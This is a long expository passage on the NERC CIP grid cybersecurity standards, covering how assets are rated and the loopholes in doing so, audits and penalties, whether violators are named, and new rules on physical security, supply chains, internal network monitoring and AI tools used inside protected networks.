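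He did not accuse anyone of trying to save money, but the incentive must have mattered. A company that listed a substation took on new costs and the possibility of fines, and the standard let the company choose its own method for deciding what to list. Even without bad faith, an engineer who believed in single-failure planning would produce a short list, and few managers would have had a reason to question it.

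In a letter later that year, FERC (2009) called the survey results "of significant concern" and pointed to the external review it had ordered. NERC never needed to build the review on the scale FERC had imagined, because it decided to remove most of the judgement from the standard.

### Designing around the rules

A company could also shorten its list by changing its equipment. CIP-002-1 covered only devices with routable or dial-up connections. A *routable protocol*, such as the Internet Protocol, puts addresses on messages so that they can pass from one network to another. An older *serial link* usually connects two devices directly. A utility could, for example, replace a device's network connection with a serial one and take the device off its list, even though the device still controlled the same circuit breaker.

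A committee that writes security standards for industrial control systems raised this objection with FERC before it approved the rule, saying that tests and experience had shown other kinds of connection to be vulnerable too. Energy producers wanted to keep the distinction because it gave them an objective test. FERC kept the distinction and told NERC to consider the committee's comment.

The evidence that utilities exploited this rule is weak. Stories have circulated in the industry of companies removing network links to avoid the standards, but they usually don't name the company. Order No. 706 shows that the incentive existed but contains no case of anyone acting on it. Motive would also be hard to prove from the equipment alone, because a serial link gives a remote attacker fewer ways in, and a security engineer might choose one for that reason. A serial link does not make a device safe,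 however, and Industroyer, the malware behind the 2016 power cut in Kyiv, included a module for serial links.

The evidence is better for *blackstart* generators, which can start without power from the grid. After a total blackout, operators use them to restart other power stations. CIP-002-1 required companies to consider facilities critical to restoration, including blackstart generators. U.S. Power, a generating company, commented to FERC that a blackstart unit might not count as critical if it was outside the restoration plan. Its owner might therefore avoid the standards by withdrawing it from the plan.

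NERC's official guidance to CIP-002-5.1 reports that one reliability coordinator, an organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area, told the drafting team it had lost 25 per cent of its blackstart resources because of the wording of version 1. NERC's technical committees also reported a reduction, which they attributed to CIP costs together with environmental rules and other risks. The guidance does not name the coordinator or the generators, and it gives too little information to separate the effect of the CIP standards from the other causes.

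Earlier drafts of version 5 had put blackstart resources in the medium category, but the drafting team moved them to low so that fewer owners would stop offering them. These generators therefore received lighter protection, even though the grid would need them most after a successful attack. A stricter rule would have worked better if owners had also been required to keep providing the service, or had been paid enough to make it worthwhile.

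### Fixed criteria and three ratings

Version 4, which NERC's board approved in January 2011, replaced each company's own method for identifying critical assets with "bright-line" criteria, such as a generating capacity or line voltage above which an asset automatically counted as critical. FERC approved version 4 in 2012 but gave NERC until 31 March 2013, more than five years after Order No. 706, to file standards that fully complied with that order.

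NERC filed version 5 in January 2013, and FERC approved it that November in Order No. 791. Companies could go straight from version 3 to version 5, so version 4 never took effect. The main change was to the treatment of equipment below the thresholds. Earlier versions had separated critical assets from all others and required almost nothing for the others. Version 5 introduced three impact ratings, with every BES cyber system rated at least low.

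Seventeen requirements in Version 5 also contained a new phrase that resembled the old loopholes. Companies had to comply in a way that would "identify, assess, and correct" deficiencies. NERC wanted to encourage companies to find and fix small problems without treating each one as a violation. FERC thought the phrase was too vague to enforce and ordered NERC to clarify or remove it. NERC removed it, and FERC's *Revised Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2016) approved the revised standards that January, along with stronger controls for low-impact assets and rules for laptops and thumb drives used at high- and medium-impact systems. The main requirements for high- and medium-impact systems took effect in July 2016.

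Fixed thresholds solved the problem that Assante had described. NERC (2012) explained that version 5 does not rely on risk assessments by individual companies. Two companies with the same equipment should get the same rating, and an auditor can check it without debating how each company thinks about risk. Fixed thresholds are somewhat less accurate, because the same transmission line can matter more in one part of the continent than another. They also give an owner just above a threshold a reason to get below it.

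The criteria retain a little of FERC's external review. A planning coordinator or transmission planner can designate a power station as necessary to avoid serious harm to the grid, which makes the station's cyber systems at least medium impact, whatever its size. The owner cannot overrule that designation with its own assessment.

### What the ratings mean

Only control centres can be rated high impact. These include centres run by reliability coordinators and centres that balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 megawatts (MW) of generation within one interconnection. Medium-impact systems include those at transmission facilities of 500 kilovolts (kV) or more and at certain large power stations. Systems that meet neither set of criteria are low impact.

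For substations below 500 kV, the standard uses a points system. Each line of 200 to 299 kV counts for 700 points, and each line of 300 to 499 kV counts for 1,300. A substation is rated medium impact if it has more than 3,000 points and connects to at least three other stations at 200 kV or higher. Three 345 kV lines to three different stations are enough, with 3,900 points. A substation with only 230 kV lines needs five to pass the points threshold, because four give 2,800 points and five give 3,500. Under version 1, the owner could have judged any of these substations unimportant.

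A system's rating determines which duties apply to it. Phillips (2023), in *Cybersecur[ing] the Electric Grid*, considers CIP-005 and CIP-007 the most important standards for defending against an attack. They contain the rules on remote access, patching and logging, shown here as they applied when version 5 took effect.

| Duty | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access by a person | No equivalent detailed rule | If the system has an outside routable connection: access through an intermediate computer, with encryption and multi-factor authentication | The same protections for all interactive remote access |
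| Security patches | No patching schedule | Check for new patches at least every 35 days, then within 35 days install them or write a dated plan to reduce the risk | The same |
| Logging | No logging duty | Record successful and failed logins and malicious code where the equipment can do so; control centres keep logs for 90 days | Record the same events, keep logs for 90 days and review a summary or sample at least every 15 days |

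With multi-factor authentication, a stolen password is not enough to log in. The intermediate computer prevents a laptop outside the protected network from connecting directly to a control system. The condition in the medium column preserves part of the incentive from version 1, because a medium-impact system with only serial connections to the outside is exempt from the remote access rules and several others.

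Companies had much lighter duties for low-impact systems. They needed policies on security awareness, physical access, electronic access and incident response. More specific controls were phased in later, and further duties were added after that. Companies did not have to list their low-impact systems individually, only the sites that contained them. Phillips accepts that limiting what companies must assess prevents an excessive burden, but worries that the limits leave a gap in protection. A company without a complete list of its devices may also take longer to find out which ones a newly discovered flaw affects.

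"Low impact" refers only to impact on the reliability of the bulk electric system. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP low impact from the ground up* gives the example of a transformer fire at a British substation, which it treats as low impact even though the fire cut power to Heathrow Airport for 18 hours and disrupted air travel around the world. Before FERC approved the first standards, a group of members of Congress had argued that every electronically connected asset should count as critical, because failures that the wider grid would survive could still harm banks, refineries and military bases. FERC took the concern seriously but answered that section 215 covered the reliability of the bulk power system, not everything that depended on it.

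### The 1,500 MW threshold

The design of a power station's equipment can change how its systems are rated. Under criterion 2.1, a plant is considered for medium impact if its units at one location have a combined capacity of at least 1,500 MW in one interconnection. The drafting team derived this figure from the largest reserves that grid operators kept for sudden losses of generation. Within such a plant, the medium rating applies only to systems that are shared by more than one unit and could, within 15 minutes, harm the operation of units totaling at least 1,500 MW.

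Suppose a plant has two 800 MW units and one control system that runs both. An intruder in that system could shut down 1,600 MW within minutes, so the system is medium impact. If the owner gives each unit its own control system, and neither system can affect the other unit, an intruder in one system could shut down only 800 MW. Both systems are then low impact unless another criterion applies, even though the plant still produces 1,600 MW.

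The separation has to cover everything that could quickly affect both units. If engineers can reprogram both control systems from the same workstation, that workstation may still meet the criterion. A shared coal delivery system might not meet it if each unit has enough fuel on hand to run for several hours.

The meaning of "shared" mattered enough to companies that they sought an official interpretation. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Interpretation* asked FERC to approve one, and FERC did so in December 2016. Under the interpretation, a company must assess whether each cyber system serves several units, without adding up the effects of separate systems. The criterion in CIP-002-8, which replaces the current version in July 2028, makes this explicit by referring to "each discrete shared" system, but keeps the same threshold and 15-minute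 test.

Tom Alrich (2015), who writes a blog on the CIP standards, defended the treatment of separated units with a thought experiment. If several small adjacent power stations, each with its own fence and controls, were enclosed by a single fence, they would become one large plant on paper. Giving all their systems a medium rating would make little sense, he argued, because the consequences of losing any one unit would be the same as before. Alrich also wrote that almost every compliance specialist he had heard discuss the subject described separation as a way to turn a medium plant into a low one. This is hearsay and does not include a count of converted plants, but it suggests that generating companies knew the option well.

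Separating control systems can improve security. An intruder who takes over one system can no longer shut down the whole plant, and the grid is much more likely to have enough reserve power to replace 800 MW than 1,600 MW. Separation also addresses a concern FERC raised in 2008, that one control system could disable many assets. If the standard gave owners no credit for separating their systems, fewer would pay to do it.

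But the owner also no longer has to patch the two systems, log activity on them or protect remote access with multi-factor authentication. If both use the same software, an intruder who finds a flaw in one may be able to exploit it in the other. They may also depend on the same supplier or maintenance staff. Assante had warned about simultaneous attacks of this kind, but criterion 2.1 does not count them because it applies to each system separately.

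Separation could raise or lower the risk of losing both units, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the shared system, with medium-impact protections, has a 2 per cent chance of a successful attack in a year. After separation, each system has weaker protection and a 5 per cent chance. If an intruder who takes over one system has a 20 per cent chance of taking over the other as well, the chance of losing both units is 5 per cent times 20 per cent, or 1 per cent, which is half the earlier risk. If the two systems are so alike that the intruder has a 60 per cent chance of taking over the other, the risk of losing both rises to 3 per cent. Under these assumptions, separation reduces that risk only if the intruder's chance of taking over the other system is below 40 per cent. In either case, the plant is more likely to lose at least one unit than it was before separation.

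It would be best for owners to separate the controls and keep the protections. They may do so, but CIP-002 does not require it. A better rule could reduce some duties for owners who separate their controls but keep basic ones such as patching, especially where the two systems use the same software. Owners would then save less money by separating their controls, and some might keep the shared system.

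## Audits, self-reports and fines, 2007 to 2026

Companies violate the CIP standards hundreds of times a year and report most of the violations themselves. Few cases end in a fine. NERC gained the power to impose fines in June 2007, when the first mandatory reliability standards took effect, and for several years it put small mistakes through much the same procedure as serious ones. It has since made the procedure quicker, but outsiders now find it harder to follow because NERC and FERC have kept the details of CIP cases secret since 2020.

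### How a violation comes to light

Suppose a utility installs a server in a medium-impact control centre and forgets to add it to the list of equipment that staff check for security patches. An engineer notices the mistake after 60 days, past CIP-007's 35-day limit for these checks. The utility can send its regional entity a *self-report*, a notice that it may have violated a standard. NERC's rules encourage self-reports but do not require them. Utilities send them mainly because doing so may reduce the penalty and because an auditor might otherwise find the problem first.

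Regional entities audit reliability coordinators, transmission operators and the companies that balance supply and demand at least once every three years. Other companies used to expect an audit about every six years, but the interval now depends on how much harm the regional entity thinks the company could do to the grid. According to NERC's *2025 CMEP and ORCP Mid-Year Report* (2025), regional entities also consider a company's internal controls, the routines it uses to catch its own mistakes. A utility that automatically compares its server list with its patching list every week should need less outside checking than one that relies on an engineer's memory.

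Regional entities can conduct audits, spot checks and investigations, and can require companies to certify their own compliance. NERC and the regional entities, known collectively as the ERO Enterprise, publish an annual plan of the risks they will concentrate on. The *2026 CMEP IP* lists risks similar to those of the year before.

The enforcement staff is small for the roughly 1,500 registered entities it oversees, so enforcement depends heavily on what companies choose to report. Just over 260 people from NERC and the regional entities attended the annual workshop for compliance staff in April 2025, though the full staff may be somewhat larger.

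### What auditors accept as evidence

An auditor first asks the company for a complete list, called a "population", of items such as its BES cyber systems or the employees with access to them, then picks a sample to examine. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) announced new templates for these requests and encouraged companies to use them when preparing.

For each sampled item, the company has to show that it did what the standard requires. A written patching procedure is necessary but shows only what staff were supposed to do, so the auditor also wants dated records, such as an export from the patching software or a screenshot of the version installed on the server. Companies generally have to keep such records for three years. Auditors also interview staff and visit sites, partly to check whether the records match what people do.

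This method is weakest when a list is incomplete. If the utility left the server off both its equipment list and its patching list, the auditor cannot pick it for the sample. A careful auditor compares the equipment list with network diagrams or scans, but these may also be incomplete.

Compliance evidence would be useful to an attacker because it describes control systems and their weaknesses. NERC and the regional entities therefore collect it through a dedicated system, the Secure Evidence Locker, and track cases in a related system called Align. NERC postponed new releases of Align in July 2024, partly to improve its security.

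### From a finding to a notice of penalty

A case that leads to a fine usually goes through these steps:

1. The regional entity checks that the standard applied to the company and that nobody has reported the same problem already.
2. It reviews the evidence, asks for more if necessary, and rates the risk to the grid as minimal, moderate or serious.
3. The company fixes the problem and tries to prevent a repeat. For a larger repair it submits a mitigation plan with deadlines, and the regional entity later verifies the work.
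4. The regional entity and the company negotiate a settlement. A company that disputes the violation or the penalty can ask for a hearing instead.
5. NERC reviews the settlement and, if it agrees, files a *notice of penalty* with FERC.
6. The penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it, which is rare, or the company appeals.

The regional entity calculates a fine from two ratings. The *violation risk factor* reflects how much harm breaking the requirement could generally do. The *violation severity level* measures how far the company fell short. Under the current patching requirement, a violation has lower severity if a check is made 35 to 50 days after the last one, moderate severity at 50 to 65 days, and high severity after a longer delay. Having no patching process is severe. The forgotten server in the example therefore has a moderate severity level, and the requirement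 has a medium risk factor.

NERC's original guidelines on sanctions combined the two ratings in a table of starting ranges:

| Risk factor | Lower severity | Moderate severity | High severity | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | $1,000 to $3,000 | $2,000 to $7,500 | $3,000 to $15,000 | $5,000 to $25,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 to $30,000 | $4,000 to $100,000 | $6,000 to $200,000 | $10,000 to $335,000 |
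| High | $4,000 to $125,000 | $8,000 to $300,000 | $12,000 to $625,000 | $20,000 to $1,000,000 |

The ranges are wide because neither rating measures the actual danger. A forgotten server behind several other defences is less dangerous than one that anybody can reach from the internet, even if both have missed the same number of checks. The regional entity accounts for this in its own risk assessment.

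It then adjusts the amount for the company's conduct. *Orange and Rockland Utilities, Inc. (ORU) Assessed a Penalty of $102,000*, a summary by the compliance firm Certrec, describes a case about the safe operating limits of equipment. The Northeast Power Coordinating Council gave the utility credit for admitting the violations and noted that it had reported them itself and cooperated throughout. In another case Certrec summarised, SERC increased a penalty because of the company's record, but disregarded one earlier violation because it had a different cause.

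### The legal ceiling

In 2005 Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation per day. FERC adjusts the maximum for inflation and raised it to $1,584,648 in January 2025. A violation that lasts a year could in theory cost more than $500 million.

In practice, fines are far smaller, partly because section 215 requires a penalty to "bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation" and to take into account the company's efforts to fix the violation promptly. Quick repairs therefore give a company a legal claim to leniency, so it has a reason to start them before the case is over. Tying penalties to seriousness also makes it hard to impose a huge fine for a weakness that no attacker has exploited. The best-known reliability penalty, $25 million against Florida Power & Light in 2009, followed a blackout and was unrelated to cybersecurity.

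Some of the largest owners of transmission lines are federal agencies, which cannot be fined for violating CIP standards. In 2014, in a case about a $19,500 fine on the Southwestern Power Administration for such violations, a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 does not authorise monetary penalties against federal agencies. These agencies must still comply with the standards, but NERC has to rely on other kinds of pressure to enforce them.

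### Why minor cases piled up

In the early years, even a trivial violation could require a mitigation plan, a settlement and a notice to FERC. The CIP standards produced many trivial violations because they set recurring deadlines for large numbers of people and devices. If a utility gives 1,000 employees access to control systems, it has to withdraw that access on time whenever one of them leaves or changes jobs. Being a day late is a violation, even if the employee is a trusted engineer who still works for the utility.

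Cases came in faster than NERC and the regional entities could close them. The same staff had to divide their time between serious violations and late paperwork. Companies also had less reason to report small mistakes, because each report could lead to months of legal work.

In September 2011 NERC introduced *find, fix, track and report*, which let a company avoid a penalty for a lesser violation it had found and fixed. The regional entity checked the facts, and NERC reported the case to FERC in a regular list instead of a separate notice. FERC accepted the programme in March 2012 for minimal-risk violations only, and later allowed it for some moderate-risk ones.

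*Compliance exceptions*, which FERC approved in 2015, simplified the process further for minimal-risk cases. The company still has to fix the problem and the regional entity keeps a record, but the case normally does not count as a past violation if the company later faces a penalty. Companies with good internal controls can also log minimal-risk problems and submit the log periodically instead of self-reporting each one.

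| Route | Usual risk | Fine | Effect on the company's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | Minimal | No | Normally does not count as a past violation |
| Find, fix, track | Minimal or moderate | No | Counts as part of its compliance history |
| Notice of penalty | Moderate or serious, or a repeated problem | Usually | Counts as a past violation |

The utility with the forgotten server would probably receive a compliance exception instead of a penalty from the table if the server was well protected in other ways and the utility had no history of similar mistakes.

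NERC told FERC that both programmes "are meeting the commission's expectations", according to *compliance monitoring and enforcement program (CMEP)*, an enforcement news page from the trade publication RTO Insider. The programmes have not fully solved the workload problem. An undated slide presentation from the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC) still listed "inordinate time spent on minimal-risk issues" among the difficulties of handling compliance exceptions.

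A lenient process for small violations can also hide a large one. Ten late patches at one company may mean that nobody there is in charge of patching, even if each violation is minor. If the regional entity closes each case separately, it can only notice the pattern by reviewing closed cases. NERC introduced standard codes for the causes of violations in early 2025, partly to make such trends easier to find.

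### What the recent counts measure

Violations of the CIP standards are still reported far more often than violations of NERC's other rules. In 2025, five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 reported violations, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). The operations and planning standard with the most reported violations, which covers the maintenance of protective equipment, accounted for 89. The violation backlog fell by nearly half during the year.

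The CIP standards give companies more opportunities to be late than the relay maintenance standards do, because they contain more tasks that a company has to repeat for each device or person. The counts also give equal weight to a forgotten signature and an unprotected control centre. For both reasons, these figures don't show that companies are much worse at cybersecurity than at maintaining relays.

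A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) found that self-reports about the CIP standards in the western region had risen by 50 per cent in four years, with notable increases in violations of the rules on patching and physical security. It lists several factors that can affect the number, including new versions of standards, the strength of companies' internal controls, and problems that spread across related companies. A company that improves its checks may report more violations even as its security improves. Separating better detection from worse performance would take repeated independent inspections of the same equipment.

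### The contractor's copy

In February 2018 NERC filed a settlement in which an unnamed utility in the western region agreed to pay $2.7 million. A contractor had copied data from the utility's network to its own, where the utility could no longer control it. More than 30,000 records were accessible on the internet for 70 days without a username or password. They included network addresses and server names for equipment that the CIP standards protected. An outside security researcher found and reported the data.

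NERC's filing did not name the utility. The *Wall Street Journal* identified it as Pacific Gas and Electric in August 2018.

The CIP standards make the registered entity responsible for protecting this information, even though the contractor had broken the utility's own rules. Excusing contractors' mistakes would give utilities a reason to outsource their riskiest work. The settlement covered two violations. At the original maximum of $1 million a day for each, the penalty for 70 days of exposure could have reached $140 million, more than fifty times what the utility paid.

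### One company, 127 violations

In January 2019, NERC filed a second settlement, for $10 million, covering 127 violations by a group of related companies. The regional entities rated 13 of the violations as serious, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal. They concluded that the violations together posed a serious risk, partly because many had lasted a long time or happened repeatedly.

According to the filing, the violations stemmed more from management than from technology. Senior managers had not been involved enough, business units had worked in isolation, and staff had treated compliance as separate from security. Besides paying the fine, the companies agreed to involve their leaders more closely and make a central department responsible for the CIP standards.

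NERC again withheld the company's name, but E&E News and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was Duke Energy, one of the largest US utilities. The fine averaged about $79,000 per violation. If the reports were right, it equaled less than four hours of Duke's revenue, which was about $24.5 billion in 2018. The money alone was unlikely to worry a company that large, though its managers may have cared more about the embarrassment and the years of closer supervision.

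This was the largest publicly known CIP penalty at the time. The 52 minimal-risk violations are a good reason to look at a company's record as a whole, because many of them might have become compliance exceptions if the regional entities had considered each on its own.

### Whether to name the violators

NERC names companies that violate its standards other than CIP. RTO Insider's page on one of these standards, *PRC-023-6*, reported in 2026 that Georgia Power would pay $175,000 under a settlement with SERC. In CIP cases, NERC for years published notices that described the violation but called the company an "unidentified registered entity".

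That compromise began to fail in 2018, when FERC received many Freedom of Information Act requests for the missing company names. Michael Mabee, a private citizen who campaigns on grid security, asked for the names in cases going back to 2010. FERC decided case by case, releasing some names and withholding others. This satisfied neither side, because campaigners had to fight for each name and companies could not predict which would become public.

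In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed a more consistent rule, under which NERC would publish the company's name, the standards it had violated and the amount of the penalty in each new case, and keep everything else confidential. The public would have learned more companies' names but fewer details of their violations.

Supporters of disclosure argued that anonymity removes much of the deterrent. A fine of a few hundred thousand dollars is trivial for a large utility, but news that it neglected security might alarm its investors, customers and state regulators. The regulators, who approve the utility's prices, could ask why it had not spent money on protection that customers had already paid for, but they cannot easily do this without knowing which utility NERC fined. Disclosure would also let the public check whether NERC treats large and small companies alike.

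Utilities and their trade associations replied that a list of violators would help attackers choose targets. Even without technical details, an attacker who knows which standard a company violated can guess where its defences are weak. The company may have fixed the fault before NERC files the notice, but the habits that caused it can persist longer. Some commenters also feared that public embarrassment would discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes, a serious concern because the regime depends on self-reports.

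The older notices sometimes described a company's equipment and failures in detail, on the assumption that nobody would know which company it was. Publishing the company's name now could let an attacker match it to a description of its network that NERC had already put online.

In September 2020 the FERC and NERC staffs abandoned their proposal and decided to disclose less. NERC would file CIP cases entirely as confidential information and stop publishing even the anonymous versions. FERC's staff would treat the filings as *critical energy infrastructure information*, a legal category for sensitive energy-system material that is exempt from disclosure. NERC would continue to publish general trends and lessons.

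There are strong reasons to keep network diagrams and unrepaired faults secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold a company's name and the size of its fine several years after the repair, especially where no detailed notice is already online. Publishing the name and fine after a delay would preserve some of the deterrent at little risk. Because of the 2020 decision, outsiders can no longer tell whether fines have grown or whether the same companies keep paying them.

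Parts of the industry want even stronger confidentiality. The *Joint Petition Improvements to Protections for CEII*, published by New England's grid operator, ISO-NE, asked FERC in June 2026 to tighten its protection of critical energy infrastructure information in general. FERC has been developing rules on such information since shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### FERC's own audits

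FERC has run its own CIP audits since fiscal year 2016, rather than relying only on NERC's account of how well companies comply, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*, a law firm's summary. Staff from NERC and the regional entities take part. Industrial Defender's *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned*, an article by a security vendor, explains that FERC's auditors request data, review documents, interview people at several levels of the company and watch staff operate the equipment.

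The audits are confidential, but FERC's staff publish an anonymized report on them each autumn. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) notes that the staff's views do not bind the Commission. A company can therefore ignore a recommendation that goes beyond the standards, though it would be unwise to ignore one that explains how auditors interpret a requirement.

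FERC's audit conclusions have been fairly reassuring. In 2024, it reported that most of the protections it examined met the mandatory requirements, but that some potential violations and security risks remained. RTO Insider's *FERC Report Finds CIP Issues Declining* reported a fall from 14 recommendations to five in a single year, and the 2025 and 2026 reports each contained three lessons. These counts are weak evidence of progress because FERC audits only a few companies a year, not necessarily the same ones, and its staff choose which problems to publish.

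FERC staff released the latest report on 13 October 2026. The fullest public account of it is *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on the standards. Two of the report's lessons are about companies that had misidentified which of their systems the standards covered.

Several owners of new wind, solar or battery plants had begun selling power before they assessed the plants' control systems under CIP-002. Some had not registered with NERC. Large plants of this kind often open in phases, and these owners had planned to register when the last phase was complete. NERC expects them to register once the working phases together exceed the size threshold, which for most such plants is 75 megavolt-amperes of generating capacity. One company operated above the threshold for more than a year before registering, and during that time it was outside the system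 of audits and self-reports.

The other error was to overlook shared control centres when rating systems. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* describes two cases in which a parent company or contractor controlled power plants for several registered operators from one place. Each operator counted only its own plants and rated its systems low impact. If four such operators each had 500 megawatts, none would meet the 1,500-megawatt threshold for a medium-impact generation control centre, but an intruder in the shared centre could reach 2,000 megawatts. FERC warned about shared control systems in 2008, but some companies were still leaving them out of their assessments in 2026.

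### AI tools inside protected networks

In the remaining lesson of the 2026 report, on AI, FERC's auditors found companies increasingly using what the report calls "super intelligence" tools in networks covered by the CIP standards. Its examples are the general-purpose assistants ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, not systems designed to run a grid. According to Ampyx Cyber, companies generally controlled the tools but differed in how they managed the tools' access.

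FERC's staff connected this access to three existing requirements of CIP-004, which cover authorising access to BES cyber systems, withdrawing it when a person no longer needs it, and controlling access to sensitive information about those systems. For example, an engineer with permission to read a substation's network diagram might ask an AI assistant to summarise it. The company then has to know whether the assistant sends the file to an outside provider, who at that provider can read it, and whether the assistant can still open it after the engineer leaves.

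The report did not create a new standard or blame AI for the mistakes in rating control centres. Ampyx Cyber goes further than FERC's staff, arguing that companies should reconsider a tool's approval whenever its abilities change. A supplier can add features or replace the underlying model without renaming the product, and the company may not have requested the change. An assistant that could only read documents when the company approved it may later be able to submit commands.

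CIP-010 requires companies to track changes to their systems against a recorded baseline of items such as software versions, open network ports and installed patches. If an AI model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can replace it without altering anything in that baseline, so a company could pass an audit of its baseline without noticing that the model had changed. The consultancy that describes this gap, and sells advice on such matters, recommends recording the model version, the tool's permissions and the points at which a person must approve its actions.

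## New duties after attacks, and how long they took, 2013 to 2026

The first CIP standards dealt mainly with keeping intruders out of a utility's most important control systems. From 2014, FERC and NERC added duties on physical attacks, suppliers, intruders already inside a network, and small sites that the earlier rules had barely covered. Utilities had to start complying with the physical security standard 19 months after FERC ordered it. For the standard on monitoring inside networks, that gap will be more than five and a half years.

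### Gunfire at Metcalf

Early on 16 April 2013, someone cut fibre-optic cables near the Metcalf substation, outside San Jose, California. One or more people then fired over 100 rifle rounds into the substation and damaged 17 transformers, which leaked cooling oil and overheated. Operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but the repairs took almost a month and cost more than $15 million. The police have never announced an arrest.

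The attack drew little national attention until the *Wall Street Journal* published a detailed account in February 2014. Senators pressed FERC to act, and on 7 March it gave NERC 90 days to submit a physical security standard. NERC filed CIP-014-1 within 11 weeks. FERC approved it in November, and the first duties took effect on 1 October 2015.

Under CIP-014, the owner of a large transmission substation must study whether losing it could cause a cascade or similar instability, and an outside party must check the study. If the substation is critical, the owner must also assess the threats to it, write a security plan and have another outside reviewer examine both. The standard does not prescribe walls, cameras or guards. The studies were due in October 2015. Owners went through these steps over roughly ten months and set their own timetables for any construction, so most new walls were built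 after the studies were due.

Two sets of attacks in late 2022 led FERC to reexamine CIP-014. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026), attackers hit six substations in Oregon and Washington that November. On 3 December, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 42,000 customers without power in cold weather. Twelve days later, FERC told NERC to study whether the standard covered enough substations, whether its risk assessment was precise enough, and whether every transmission substation needed minimum protection.

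NERC answered in April 2023 that the coverage was broad enough. It also opposed a fixed minimum, arguing that this would not protect against a sophisticated or coordinated attack, and preferred to combine security measures with spare equipment and better preparation. It agreed that the risk assessment requirement was too vague, and said that companies therefore did the studies inconsistently and that some studies lacked technical rigour.

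The two attacks led to CIP-014-4, which FERC approved on 10 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 October 2028. Owners of the most important substations must document their study method, run dynamic simulations of how generators and voltages behave in the seconds after a substation fails, and take account of neighbouring substations under a new 1,500-foot rule. Ampyx Cyber points out that the standard still covers the same substations as before, and that the others still have no minimum level of protection.

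### Suppliers and SolarWinds

In 2014, security researchers found that attackers had planted malware called Havex in software on the websites of industrial control system suppliers. A utility could infect its systems by downloading what looked like an ordinary update. FERC cited malware campaigns of this kind in Order No. 829 of July 2016, which gave NERC a year from the order's effective date to write a supply chain standard. Commissioner Cheryl LaFleur dissented because she thought FERC should first seek more comment on what a workable standard would contain.

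NERC filed CIP-013-1 in September 2017, along with changes to two other standards. FERC approved them in Order No. 850 in October 2018. Companies were due to comply from July 2020, but FERC postponed the date to 1 October because of the pandemic.

CIP-013 requires a utility to have a plan for managing supplier risk when it buys high- or medium-impact systems. Its purchasing process has to cover, among other things, how suppliers report security incidents, disclose known flaws and control their own remote access. The duty falls on the utility because section 215 gives FERC no authority over software companies. The standard did not require utilities to renegotiate existing contracts, and it does not hold them responsible if a supplier breaks its promises.

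In December 2020, ten weeks after CIP-013 took effect, the security company FireEye revealed that attackers had tampered with Orion, a network management product made by SolarWinds. They had inserted their code before SolarWinds digitally signed the software, and up to 18,000 customers installed the tampered version. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. NERC's information-sharing centre later said that about a quarter of the nearly 1,500 utilities that shared data with it had installed the software, though fewer had used it in operational technology.

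SolarWinds had sent out the malicious updates that spring, before CIP-013 took effect, but the standard would probably not have stopped them anyway. A companion rule in CIP-010 requires a utility to check that software comes from the claimed source and that nobody has altered it since. The Orion update would have passed because it did come from SolarWinds. A good questionnaire might have exposed weak security at the supplier, but only if the supplier knew about it and admitted it. CIP-013 would have been more useful after the discovery, when utilities needed prompt information from SolarWinds.

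In a September 2025 rule, FERC directed NERC to address further supply chain risks and to extend the standards to certain other equipment connected to protected networks. NERC has 18 months from the rule's effective date to submit the changes.

### Intruders already inside

SolarWinds also exposed a weakness in perimeter defences. An attacker who arrives inside a trusted update does not have to break through the perimeter, and the CIP standards did not require companies to monitor activity inside it. FERC cited the attack when it proposed a new standard in January 2022, and a year later it issued Order No. 887, which directed NERC to develop one. NERC had 15 months from the order's effective date to file the standard, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Orders Development of New Internal Network Security Monitoring Standards*, a law firm's summary.

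Internal monitoring starts with a record of normal traffic. If an engineer's workstation that usually communicates with five relays suddenly contacts 50, using a protocol it has never used, the monitoring system alerts the security staff. The engineer may have a good reason, or an intruder may have taken over the workstation. The new standard, set out in FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), requires companies to detect and evaluate unusual activity and keep the relevant data. Because intruders often try to erase their traces, companies must also stop anyone from deleting or altering that data.

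The standard covers all high-impact systems, and medium-impact systems with an outside routable connection. NERC limited monitoring to the networks inside a company's electronic perimeter. FERC approved the standard in June 2025 but wanted monitoring to include the systems outside the perimeter that control electronic and physical access, such as the server that checks passwords. An intruder who controls that server can enter the protected network as a trusted user.

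FERC was partly to blame for this disagreement because Order No. 887 applied to the "CIP-networked environment", a term FERC had not defined. NERC read it more narrowly than FERC intended. FERC clarified the term in its 2025 approval order, No. 907, and gave NERC another year to extend the standard. NERC filed CIP-015-2 in June 2026, and FERC approved it on 10 August.

The duties now arrive in four stages, which Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* (2026) lists:

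- October 2028: high-impact systems, and medium-impact systems with outside connections at control centres.
- October 2029: the related access control systems at control centres.
- October 2030: the other medium-impact systems with outside connections, such as those at substations and power stations.
- October 2031: the access control systems for those sites.

The last stage comes almost 11 years after the discovery of the SolarWinds attack.

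### Many small sites at once

The impact ratings mostly assess systems one at a time, but one intruder may be able to reach many small sites. For instance, if a maintenance company can log in to dozens of solar plants, an attacker with its passwords could shut them all down together, even though each plant's systems are rated low impact.

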